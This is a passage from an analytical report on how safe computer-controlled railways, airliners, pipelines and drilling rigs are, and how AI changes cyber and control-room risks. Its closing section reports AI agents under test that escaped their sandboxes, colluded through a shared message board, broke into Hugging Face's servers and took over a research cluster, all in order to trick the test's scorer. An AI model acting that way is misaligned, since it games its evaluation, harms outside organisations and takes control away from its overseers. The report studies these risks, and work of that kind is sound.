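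Dulac and colleagues also criticise a definition that counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. An air traffic system with 30,000 flights and three crashes a day could meet this definition. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that the debate confuses reliability with safety. For example, an operator who breaks a bad rule to prevent an accident acts safely but not reliably.

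The best reply is that the practices can help even if the theory overstates how many accidents they can prevent. Better reporting and follow-up could have prevented the Fort Totten collision. We can't settle the dispute with Perrow from the table, because it contains only failures. An organisation that goes twenty years without a disaster may be well run or lucky, and we would need accident rates from many comparable organisations to tell which.

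### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

All three theories have to account for the people who supervise the computers. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make their job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the rest, which usually means watching the computer and taking over when something unusual happens.

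Operators then lose the skills they need for taking over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after months of watching a computer may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a beginner does. Knowledge also fades without use, and a person who has not been controlling the process has little sense of its current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this, even though emergencies require more skill than normal operation.

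Monitoring is difficult too. Studies of vigilance have found that even motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. An operator also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and uses more information than a person. Automation may also hide a fault by compensating for it. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the descent path as the aircraft lost speed.

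The accidents support much of this argument. The Air France co-pilots had never practised hand-flying at high altitude, and the NTSB thought the operator of the striking train at Fort Totten had probably come to trust the automatic system. But she had been driving trains for only a few months, so this was not a case of lost skill. Lost skill doesn't explain Deepwater Horizon either, since people were already running the well. Other crews kept control after losing their airspeed readings, which suggests that supervisors can cope if the fault is clear enough or their training is good enough.

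Bainbridge recommended that operators control the system manually for part of every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

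### Remedies

Designers can guard against false measurements by comparing independent sources and stopping an automatic action if the sources disagree, as the revised MCAS does with two sensors. Two readings can't show which one is wrong, so this works only for functions the aircraft can safely do without. A function that must keep running needs a third source or another way to determine the correct value.

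After Fort Totten, WMATA began working on a better program for detecting lost trains, starting by reducing false alarms. The NTSB also wanted each alert to lead to a specific action, such as stopping or slowing trains. A required action matters as much as fewer false alarms, because the old alarms had required no particular response.

Mode confusion is harder to fix with a display alone. Bainbridge suggested showing operators the target values the automation is following, but doubted they would watch the screen if the computer rarely failed, so she also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. The Turkish Airlines crew needed something more noticeable than the autothrottle mode shown on their displays.

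Separate hardware interlocks can protect against software faults. Leveson and Turner found related software problems in the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20. Nobody was injured by the Therac-20, which had such interlocks, but six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25, which relied more on software. The manufacturer added hardware safeguards to the Therac-25 after a recall in 1987.

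After changing a system, staff need to test the function they may have damaged. The NTSB concluded that WMATA's improved track-circuit test would have revealed the Fort Totten fault. Design can also prevent some mistakes. Dulac and colleagues suggest colour coding and plugs that fit only the right socket. Such plugs might have prevented the backwards connection in Deepwater Horizon's yellow pod.

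People need a way to report near misses without fear. At the time of the Fort Totten investigation, the Federal Railroad Administration was testing a confidential reporting scheme run by independent third parties, in which a review team oversaw the response to each problem. The NTSB recommended non-punitive reporting for WMATA and other transit agencies. But WMATA already knew about the Rosslyn near misses, so the NTSB also told it to make sure that employees received, understood and followed safety bulletins.

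## Has computer control made these systems safer on balance?

Computer control has probably made airliners and trains safer, although nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the computers. The published figures don't show whether it has done the same for pipelines and drilling rigs.

A list of failures can't settle the question either, because it leaves out the accidents that computers prevented. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents in 2025. In two of them, an airliner responded to an alert from its collision-avoidance equipment and one person was seriously injured. If either response prevented a collision, the list doesn't show the lives saved.

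Such a list also leaves out exposure, meaning how many hours the systems operated. The blog Shape of Code remarked that in its first ten years, nobody had attributed an accident with 100 or more deaths to faulty software. Without the hours of operation, this doesn't show that software is safe. We need accident rates and an account of what else changed while they fell.

### Airliners

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts commercial jets into four generations, each with more automation than the one before. The rates are ten-year averages per million flights. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair.

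| Generation | Main new equipment | Ten years ending | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Early autopilots | About 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | About 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight-management computers, terrain warnings | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | Flight-control computers that can limit pilots' inputs (fly-by-wire) | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

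The fatal accident rate for generation 4 is about one sixtieth of the rate for generation 1, but the two figures are more than 40 years apart. Over that time, airlines also began training crews to work together better and introduced formal safety management. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

Generations 3 and 4 flew during the same decade, so comparing them is fairer. Generation 4's fatal accident rate was about a third of generation 3's. But many generation 3 aircraft are older, and the two groups may fly for different airlines on different routes.

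Airbus's choices about what to count have a modest effect on the comparison. It puts the 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two MCAS crashes count against the less automated group. Generation 3 made roughly 14 million flights a year and had about 20 fatal accidents in the decade, so removing those two would lower its rate by about a tenth. Airbus also leaves out the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171, a generation 4 Boeing 787, which killed 260 people. Investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise generation 4's total of fatal accidents from about six to about seven.

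A closer comparison is between the original A320 family, which has fly-by-wire controls, and its main competitor, the 737-600 to 737-900, which does not. Boeing's figures show that over their working lives, the A320s have had 0.07 hull losses with deaths per million flights and the 737s 0.08. The A320 entered service about ten years earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so its real advantage may be larger. Still, the figures suggest that fly-by-wire explains only part of the gap between Airbus's generations. They don't measure the value of autopilots, which both types have.

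The best evidence that particular equipment improves safety comes from the kinds of accident that engineers designed it to prevent. According to Airbus, the rate at which crews flew controllable aircraft into the ground or water fell by 87 per cent between aircraft generations 2 and 3, after the introduction of better navigation displays and terrain warnings. The displays and warnings inform the pilots but don't fly the aircraft, so the fall shows the benefit of computers more than of computer control.

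Fatal loss of control in flight fell by 91 per cent between generation 3 and generation 4 aircraft, and Airbus's *Accident Rates* reports none for generation 4 in the past decade. Fly-by-wire protections are meant to produce this kind of fall, but Airbus's definition excludes accidents caused mainly by an aircraft system failure. The category can therefore cover the accidents that the protections prevent but omit some that they cause.

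Accident rates for a single year depend heavily on the source. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 in 2024 (newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026)). Eight were fatal, including Air India 171, or 0.21 per million flights. Airbus, which covers fewer flights, counted three fatal accidents, or 0.09 per million.

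### British trains before and after automatic protection

Britain has unusually good data on fatal train accidents. By the end of 2003, it had fitted the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes trains that pass certain signals at red or approach them too fast. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, classified every fatal collision, derailment and overrun since 1967 by whether automatic train protection could have prevented it. Grouping his figures into three periods gives these rates per billion train-kilometres:

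| Period | Collisions after a train passed a red signal into another's path | Other preventable accidents | Accidents protection could not have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1986 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 1987–2001 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2002–2019 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

At the earlier rate, about ten collisions that train protection could have prevented would have happened between 2002 and 2019, but none did. However, accidents that train protection could not have prevented also fell, by 88 per cent. If the same general improvement had reduced the preventable collisions by 88 per cent, we would expect only about 1.3 of them, with a better than one-in-four chance of none.

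The earlier trend makes TPWS the more likely explanation. Between the first two periods, the rate of non-preventable accidents fell by more than half while the rate of these collisions stayed level, so whatever was making the rest of the railway safer had not reduced them. Drivers also kept passing red signals after TPWS was introduced. *Britain's railways still safest in Europe*, from the industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), gives 307 cases in 2018–19, and RSSB's *Train operations* describes the number as rising over the three years to 2023–24.

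TPWS can account for at most about 45 per cent of the fall in the total rate between the second and third periods, because that is the share that came from preventable accidents. Evans calls TPWS a "major – though far from the only" contributor to the fall in expected deaths. In his model, it reduced expected deaths in 2003 from 4.1 a year to 2.5. The railway also retired its old slam-door carriages, and RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* credits recommendations from the branch's investigations with lasting improvements.

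The run without fatal accidents ended with a derailment at Carmont in 2020. In October 2024, two passenger trains collided at Talerddig in Wales, killing one passenger. According to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*, the line used the European Train Control System and the rails were slippery. Even when a computer orders a train to brake, the wheels may not grip slippery rails well enough to stop it in time.

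The European evidence is less clear. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) summarises another study by Evans, which found that trains passing red signals caused 40 per cent of the accidents in the 1990s but 21 per cent in the 2010s. He attributes the fall to train protection. But PACTS, a British transport safety council, describes his European work as showing that the mix of causes had not changed over the long term. If so, accidents of all kinds fell at similar rates, and train protection explains less of the improvement.

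### Pipelines and rigs

PHMSA's *National Pipeline Performance Measures* include a rate per mile for serious incidents on liquid pipelines, meaning those that kill or hospitalize someone. Such incidents are too rare to reveal the effect of one kind of equipment. Spills are more common. Kinder Morgan's *Notable Releases from Onshore Liquid Pipeline Right-of-Way* puts the rate for the rest of the American industry at 0.305 notable releases per 1,000 miles in 2022, 0.344 in 2023 and 0.295 in 2024. These figures show no clear trend, and because they begin long after companies adopted SCADA, they can't show what difference it made.

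The industry prefers to measure incidents against the amount of oil delivered. API reports that incidents per million barrels fell by 31 per cent while deliveries rose by 25 per cent. If both figures cover the same years, the number of incidents fell by only about 14 per cent. The increase in deliveries is also measured from 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand for fuel. For corrosion, incidents per mile of pipeline is a better measure, because a pipe rusts regardless of how much oil it carries.

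API credits leak detection, inspection tools and safety management together, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. Companies have also been replacing pipes laid before the 1970s, which PHMSA has tracked since 2005.

The National Academies' *Transmission Pipelines and Land Use* (2004) found that pipelines were the safest way overall to move petroleum. Most other methods had at least twice the rate of deaths, injuries, fires and explosions per ton-mile. This is a good reason to prefer pipelines to trucks, but it doesn't show that computer control made pipelines safer.

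For drilling rigs, the SafeOCS data cover equipment failures only since 2017. They contain no comparable period without computers.

### Are failures rarer but more severe?

The National Research Council claimed in 2007 that automation tends to make failures less likely but more severe, because people use it to control things they could not control unaided. It gave the example that if computers allow aircraft to fly closer together, air traffic controllers may have too many aircraft, too close together, to manage when the computers fail. The council cited a 1997 handbook chapter for the general claim and gave no accident data.

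Aviation has clearly become safer, so the first half of the claim is at least plausible. The overall record offers little support for the second half. In Boeing's figures, deaths on board per fatal accident averaged 48 from 1959 to 2015 and 36 from 2016 to 2025, or 42 with Air India 171 included. The share of accidents that were fatal also fell, from 32 per cent to 10 per cent. On British railways, Evans found no significant trend in deaths per fatal accident.

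These averages don't refute the council's claim, though, because they cover accidents of every kind, and better cabins or firefighting could have offset any increase in severity due to automation. A proper test would take a single activity and compare accidents in which automation failed with accidents in which people were in control. That would leave few cases to compare, and the two MAX crashes alone account for 346 of the 1,115 deaths on board from 2016 to 2025.

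There is better evidence that one fault can affect many machines at once. The loss of voice contact in California in 2004 disrupted about 800 flights. According to the council, recalls due to software problems affected more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators between 1990 and 2000. The suspected flaw in the A320's software may have required a fix on about 6,000 jets. None of these faults caused a mass disaster, but they show how automation could turn many small, separate risks into one large one. An average over past accidents will not reflect a disaster of that size until the first one happens.

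### Why testing can't prove that a failure is rare enough

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability of seeing no failures in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is 5 per cent when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/T per hour.

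The target on the Cambrian line was roughly one failure in a billion hours. To show that any system meets that target, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single unit about 340,000 years. Testing many units at once would shorten the wait, but according to Boeing, all the world's commercial jets together had flown only 1.97 billion hours by the end of 2025. That record would fall short even if every jet had carried the same computer and it had never failed.

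*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines possible shortcuts. One is to record how quickly a program improves as engineers remove its bugs, then extrapolate. For one of six programs in an experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to less than 0.001 after the sixth. A flight-control program handling ten inputs a second would need a probability of about three in a thousand trillion to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

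Another shortcut is to run two separately written programs. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers could test each program to the 100,000-hour level, but Butler and Finelli point out that testing whether the failures are independent would again take an impractical amount of time.

Their argument has an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and are quick to test. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years. This exception may help with a simple shut-off system, but not with an aircraft's flight controls, which need new commands many times a second.

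Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They showed that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

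Certification therefore relies mainly on how engineers developed the software. Aviation regulators expect manufacturers to trace each part of a program to a requirement, review it, test it and have other people check the work. The checks are stricter for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Past failure rates of similar parts help engineers assess hardware, but they are of little use for software, because it doesn't wear out and its design faults are there from the start.

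Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence than testing alone. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers must design a system with proof in mind, for example by limiting how many parts interact. But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so it would not have helped with the Qantas filter if the specification had also overlooked two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

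We should therefore treat a certificate as evidence of careful work, not as a measured failure rate. The National Research Council was more critical, calling some certification schemes largely ineffective and others counterproductive. It also observed that developers of critical software use basically the same methods as other developers, but do more reviews and testing. The low accident rates of modern airliners suggest that careful development, backups, trained crews and investigation work well together, but they can't show how much of that success is due to certification.

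## How much danger comes from attackers, and from AI placed in control rooms?

Attackers have derailed trams, cut off electricity and wrecked machinery, but no public investigation appears to have firmly attributed a death to a cyberattack on a control system. That may change, because AI models are quickly getting better at breaking into computer networks. Companies are also starting to use AI in the systems that control physical equipment, where a wrong output could cause an accident even without an attacker.

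The usual safety calculations are of little use against attackers. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) points out that railway engineers design for random, independent faults, whereas an attacker can cause several failures at once or send false data that looks plausible. An estimate that two sensors will almost never fail together does not hold if someone can tamper with both.

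### Attacks on offices and attacks on controls

In May 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, and demanded a ransom. There is no public evidence that they reached the computers that run the pumps and valves. The company itself shut down the pipeline, partly because it feared the attack would spread, and began restarting it five days later. By then many filling stations in the south-east had run out of fuel.

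Other attackers have reached the physical controls:

| Attack | Physical effect | Known casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Trams in Łódź, Poland, 2008 | Four trams derailed | 12 injured |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges destroyed, by outside estimates | None |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | None |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | None |
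| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Petrochemical plant shut down | None |

These attackers had very different resources. A 14-year-old boy derailed the trams, while most experts believe that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet.

Triton did little damage but is the most worrying case for safety engineers, because it targeted the plant's safety instrumented system. Disabling a protection system doesn't cause an accident by itself, but it may leave nothing to stop the next dangerous fault. In this case the safety equipment detected a problem and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the attack.

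Attackers can also exploit fail-safe design. In Poland in 2023, attackers halted trains by sending false stop commands, according to Athar and colleagues. Stopping was the safe response for each train, but it let outsiders disrupt the railway without defeating its protection.

The count of zero deaths covers only attacks on control systems. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. The count may also miss cases. Robert M. Lee, a specialist in industrial cybersecurity, says industrial sites rarely keep the data investigators need to tell an attack from a breakdown.

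### How a disputed explosion entered the record

At 11:03 p.m. on 5 August 2008, the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan oil pipeline exploded at a valve station near Refahiye in eastern Turkey. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), more than 30,000 barrels of oil spilled, and the line stayed shut until 25 August. The control room did not learn of the explosion for 40 minutes. Turkey's government blamed a malfunction, while the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed separatist group, claimed responsibility.

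A third explanation appeared six years later, in December 2014. Bloomberg's *Mysterious '08 pipeline blast in Turkey opened new cyberwar era* cited four unnamed people who said hackers had entered the network through surveillance cameras, silenced the alarms and raised the pressure in the pipe. American intelligence officials suspected Russia, which went to war with Georgia three days after the explosion, but two of the sources called the evidence circumstantial. The pipeline's operator in Turkey said nobody had tampered with its computers.

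The story spread quickly. Within days, Lindsay (2014), in *Cyber Attack*, discussed the explosion as a possible second case alongside Stuxnet. Eurasianet's *U.S. Intelligence* stated in its headline that Russia had sabotaged the pipeline, but its first sentence said only that the explosion "may have been" a Russian cyberattack. The Repository of Industrial Security Incidents (RISI) also lists the explosion in its *Online Incident Database* (2015), which was last updated on 28 January 2015, six weeks after Bloomberg's report.

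In June 2015, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on an internal audit that contradicted much of Bloomberg's account. According to Lee's summary of the findings, the pipeline had no security cameras until after the explosion, and its valve stations had no wireless network to tamper with. The audit also found that there were explosives at the site, whereas Bloomberg's sources had said that investigators found no evidence of a bomb. Lee had doubted the story from the start, mainly because nobody had presented any real evidence for it.

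Neither the audit nor the official investigation appears to be public, so outsiders can't check them. BP, the pipeline's largest owner, had a reason to favour sabotage as the explanation, since it cited "an act of terrorism" in a legal dispute over missed deliveries. But if there were no cameras, the hackers can't have entered the way Bloomberg's sources described. Those sources treated the silent alarms as a sign of hacking, but unreliable leak detection could also explain them, and Idaho National Laboratory notes that it had been a concern for about 18 months. On the public evidence, a cyberattack is the least supported of the three explanations.

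RISI had stopped updating before the rebuttal came out, so later researchers who used it found only the original claim. Ogie counts one Turkish incident among the repository's 242, which must be this explosion. Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Past Cybersecurity-Related Incidents in the Process Industry and the Like*, state as fact that attackers caused the explosion through the control system. They cite the US Department of Homeland Security, which is also how they cite RISI, so a reader could easily conclude that the American government had confirmed the attack.

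Idaho National Laboratory later turned the story into a training scenario with both hackers and an explosives team. The report includes a clear disclaimer that the scenario is "not a representation of the actual events". But the scenario uses the name and date of the real explosion and lists 134 signs of the attack that staff might have noticed, so a reader who skips the disclaimer could mistake it for history.

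### What the reviews count

Iaiani and colleagues collected 78 incidents at chemical, petrochemical, energy and water facilities. They included deliberate attacks and accidental infections, and sorted the incidents by their effects:

| Effect | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Major accident | 2 |
| Large economic loss | 5 |
| Full or partial shutdown | 9 |
| Operational technology affected, without severe consequences | 28 |
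| Data lost or corrupted | 6 |
| Minor trouble with office computers | 28 |

Both major accidents were on pipelines, and neither killed anyone. One is evidently the Turkish explosion. The other may be the 1982 explosion of a Siberian gas pipeline, which RISI attributes to a malicious program planted by the CIA. Ogie notes that some sources blame poor construction instead. If the Siberian explosion is the second accident, the review contains no major accident that researchers agree was a cyberattack.

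Of the 45 incidents that affected operational technology, 23 were accidental, usually caused by a program that infects any vulnerable computer. Such programs also explain why 32 of the 78 incidents date from 2000 to 2004, when a few of these programs spread around the world. The number of incidents was roughly constant after that.

In this collection, no infection confined to office computers affected a physical process. But such an infection may still lead managers to stop a process that the attackers never touched, as happened later at Colonial Pipeline, in 2021.

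In *Analysis of physical and cyber security-related events* (2018), Casson Moreno, Reniers and colleagues counted 300 deliberate acts against chemical and process facilities from 1970 to 2017. Explosives were the most common method, and only 11 per cent of the events were cyberattacks. They searched seven official or industry accident databases for cyberattacks and found none. They took 31 events from RISI, so it must have supplied nearly all of the roughly 33 cyberattacks.

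Attacks may rarely cause accidents serious enough for the official databases, or those databases may have no good way to record an attack. Either way, much of the statistical evidence depends on a single archive that accepted disputed cases and closed in 2015, so the evidence is too weak to support a rate of attacks per plant or per year.

### Confirmed attacks since 2025

Recent attacks are better documented because government agencies have publicly described several of them. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and water flowed out for about four hours before anyone noticed. Nobody was hurt. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

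In October 2025, Canada's cybersecurity agency warned of three intrusions by activists, who had changed the water pressure at a local utility, set off false alarms at an oil and gas company, and altered the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo. The agency said the change at the silo could have become dangerous if staff had not caught it in time.

The most serious of these attacks, on 29 December 2025, hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that heats homes for almost half a million people. CERT Polska, the national response team, reported in January 2026 that the attackers had damaged control equipment and cut the grid operator's contact with the wind and solar farms. The farms kept generating and the heating stayed on, but the attackers seem to have wanted to destroy equipment, so this was a near miss.

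Athar and colleagues also list a 2025 attack on Ukraine's state railway. It took down online ticket sales, but the trains kept running.

### How AI changes what attackers can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's office network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

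Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a second range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office-computing part, so the result was little evidence of whether it could attack a plant. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six.

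Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, and the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck. The trend over many models is stronger evidence. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year, and two later models exceeded that trend. AISI cautions that its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so it can no longer measure the best models well.

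In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" under the company's safety framework (quoted in Goryachev, 2026). Critical is the framework's highest level, which the 2025 version reserved for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Goryachev reports that Astra found two previously unknown flaws during OpenAI's testing.

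Outside testers were more cautious about well-defended targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Astra scored 52 per cent on evading detection, against 51 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results seem hard to reconcile with the Critical label, though the two assessments may have used different targets. The label is a company's judgment about what its model might do and does not measure the danger to any particular plant.

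AISI's ranges are also easier to attack than a defended plant, because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending that network, and setting off an alert has no penalty. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Separately, some AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in 2026 tests, including one of AISI's own.

Even an intruder who controls a plant's computers may not be able to cause a disaster. A remote attacker can't switch off mechanical safeguards like the backup valves at San Bruno, and people on site can close valves or stop machines by hand. The simulated results don't show how often such safeguards would work, and Triton shows that attackers may target electronic safeguards first.

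AI can also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, but plants may benefit less than offices. Many industrial devices have no built-in security, and companies design them to last for decades (Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues, 2021, *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures*). Finding a flaw in one doesn't help much if the operator can't update it without stopping the plant.

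In the near term, AI seems more likely to cause shutdowns like Colonial Pipeline's than explosions. AI models have done best on simulated office networks, and an attacker who disrupts a company's office network can halt its work without understanding pumps or overcoming safety valves.

### AI inside operational technology

Most AI in these industries monitors equipment rather than controlling it. Railway companies, for example, use machine vision for inspection and software to detect signs of wear. If such a program misses a crack, people may still find it in an ordinary inspection, provided the company has kept those inspections.

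A few AI systems do control equipment. In 2018, Google began letting an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres. The system chose new settings every five minutes, but the ordinary control system checked them against safety limits before applying them, and operators could take over at any time. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI program control part of a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Each program managed only one process. A general-purpose language model would be harder to check in advance because it can produce a far wider range of outputs.

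In December 2025, the American agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners from several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies advise companies to ask first whether an ordinary program could do the job. If not, the company should test the AI away from the live process, keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and make sure staff can bypass the AI when it fails. They also advise against relying on language models for safety decisions, and warn that operators may lose manual skills if they depend on AI. In 1983, Bainbridge described the same problem with ordinary automation.

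The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI, with no connection from the AI back to the controls. This limits what an attacker could do through the AI, but it also means the AI can only give advice. In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners published broader principles on connecting operational technology to other networks, including having a plan to isolate the plant in an emergency. All of this guidance is voluntary.

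The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records, and design for accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them until December 2027. Until then, companies can install such systems without meeting these requirements, although other safety laws still apply.

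The Act is less clear about which systems it covers. One of its articles defines a safety component broadly enough to include any part whose failure endangers people or property. But a recital, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. That description fits an AI that monitors water pressure for danger, but it fits poorly with an AI that runs the pumps, even though a mistake by that AI could be just as dangerous. Trains and aircraft come mainly under separate EU safety laws, and lawmakers are to take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those laws. The list of critical infrastructure does not mention oil pipelines or drilling rigs.

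No public investigation appears to have traced a physical accident on a railway, pipeline, airliner or drilling rig to AI of this kind. The closest precedents are road accidents. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had put a safety driver in the car to catch the software's mistakes, but the driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that Uber had not done enough to prevent such inattention.

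The lack of industrial accidents attributed to AI is only weak evidence that AI is safe in control rooms. Few companies let AI control anything dangerous, and nobody appears to publish how many hours it has spent doing so. If an operator made a fatal mistake by following an AI's advice, investigators might record it as human error unless they could see the advice.

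## How do these hazards compare with those of advanced AI?

Failures of trains, pipelines, aircraft and drilling rigs have killed people, and investigators can explain how. Some researchers expect far greater losses from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Nothing close to that has happened, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is. But in 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations, which their developers had not intended, so some of the early steps towards such a catastrophe are possible.

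### Three hazards and the steps they need

The first hazard is loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel defined this in September 2026 as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The second is large-scale misuse, in which people use AI to do harm they could not otherwise do.

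The third is slower, as many smaller harms could wear down the infrastructure, institutions and skills that a society needs to recover from a shock. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the extreme version accumulative existential risk and contrasts it with decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss her distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

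Each hazard requires several steps. In this table, "observed" means that a step affected real systems, even if it began in a developer's test.

| Hazard | Step | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An AI system pursues its task in a way its developer did not intend | Observed |
| | It gets past technical limits and reaches outside computers | Observed |
| | Separate agents cooperate without permission | Observed |
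| | It hides its actions from the people in charge | Crude trials during tests |
| | It keeps running despite determined efforts to stop it | Not observed |
| | It gains enough power to do irreversible harm | Not observed |
| Misuse | Someone gets around a model's refusal to help | Observed |
| | The model lets attackers do much more than before | Shown in cyber tests, with little good evidence from real attacks |
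| | The attack defeats other safeguards and causes mass harm | Not observed |
| Gradual erosion | Important organisations come to depend on AI | Under way |
| | People lose the ability to manage without it | Known from ordinary automation, unclear for advanced AI |
| | Weaknesses combine until society cannot recover from a shock | Not observed |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using programs and other tools, and switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. Each agent had its own sandbox, a virtual computer meant to be isolated from the internet and the other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on difficult tasks found ways to leave each other messages and reach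 the internet through a shared service. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 19 July they had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

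METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour, working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. In their recorded reasoning, the agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

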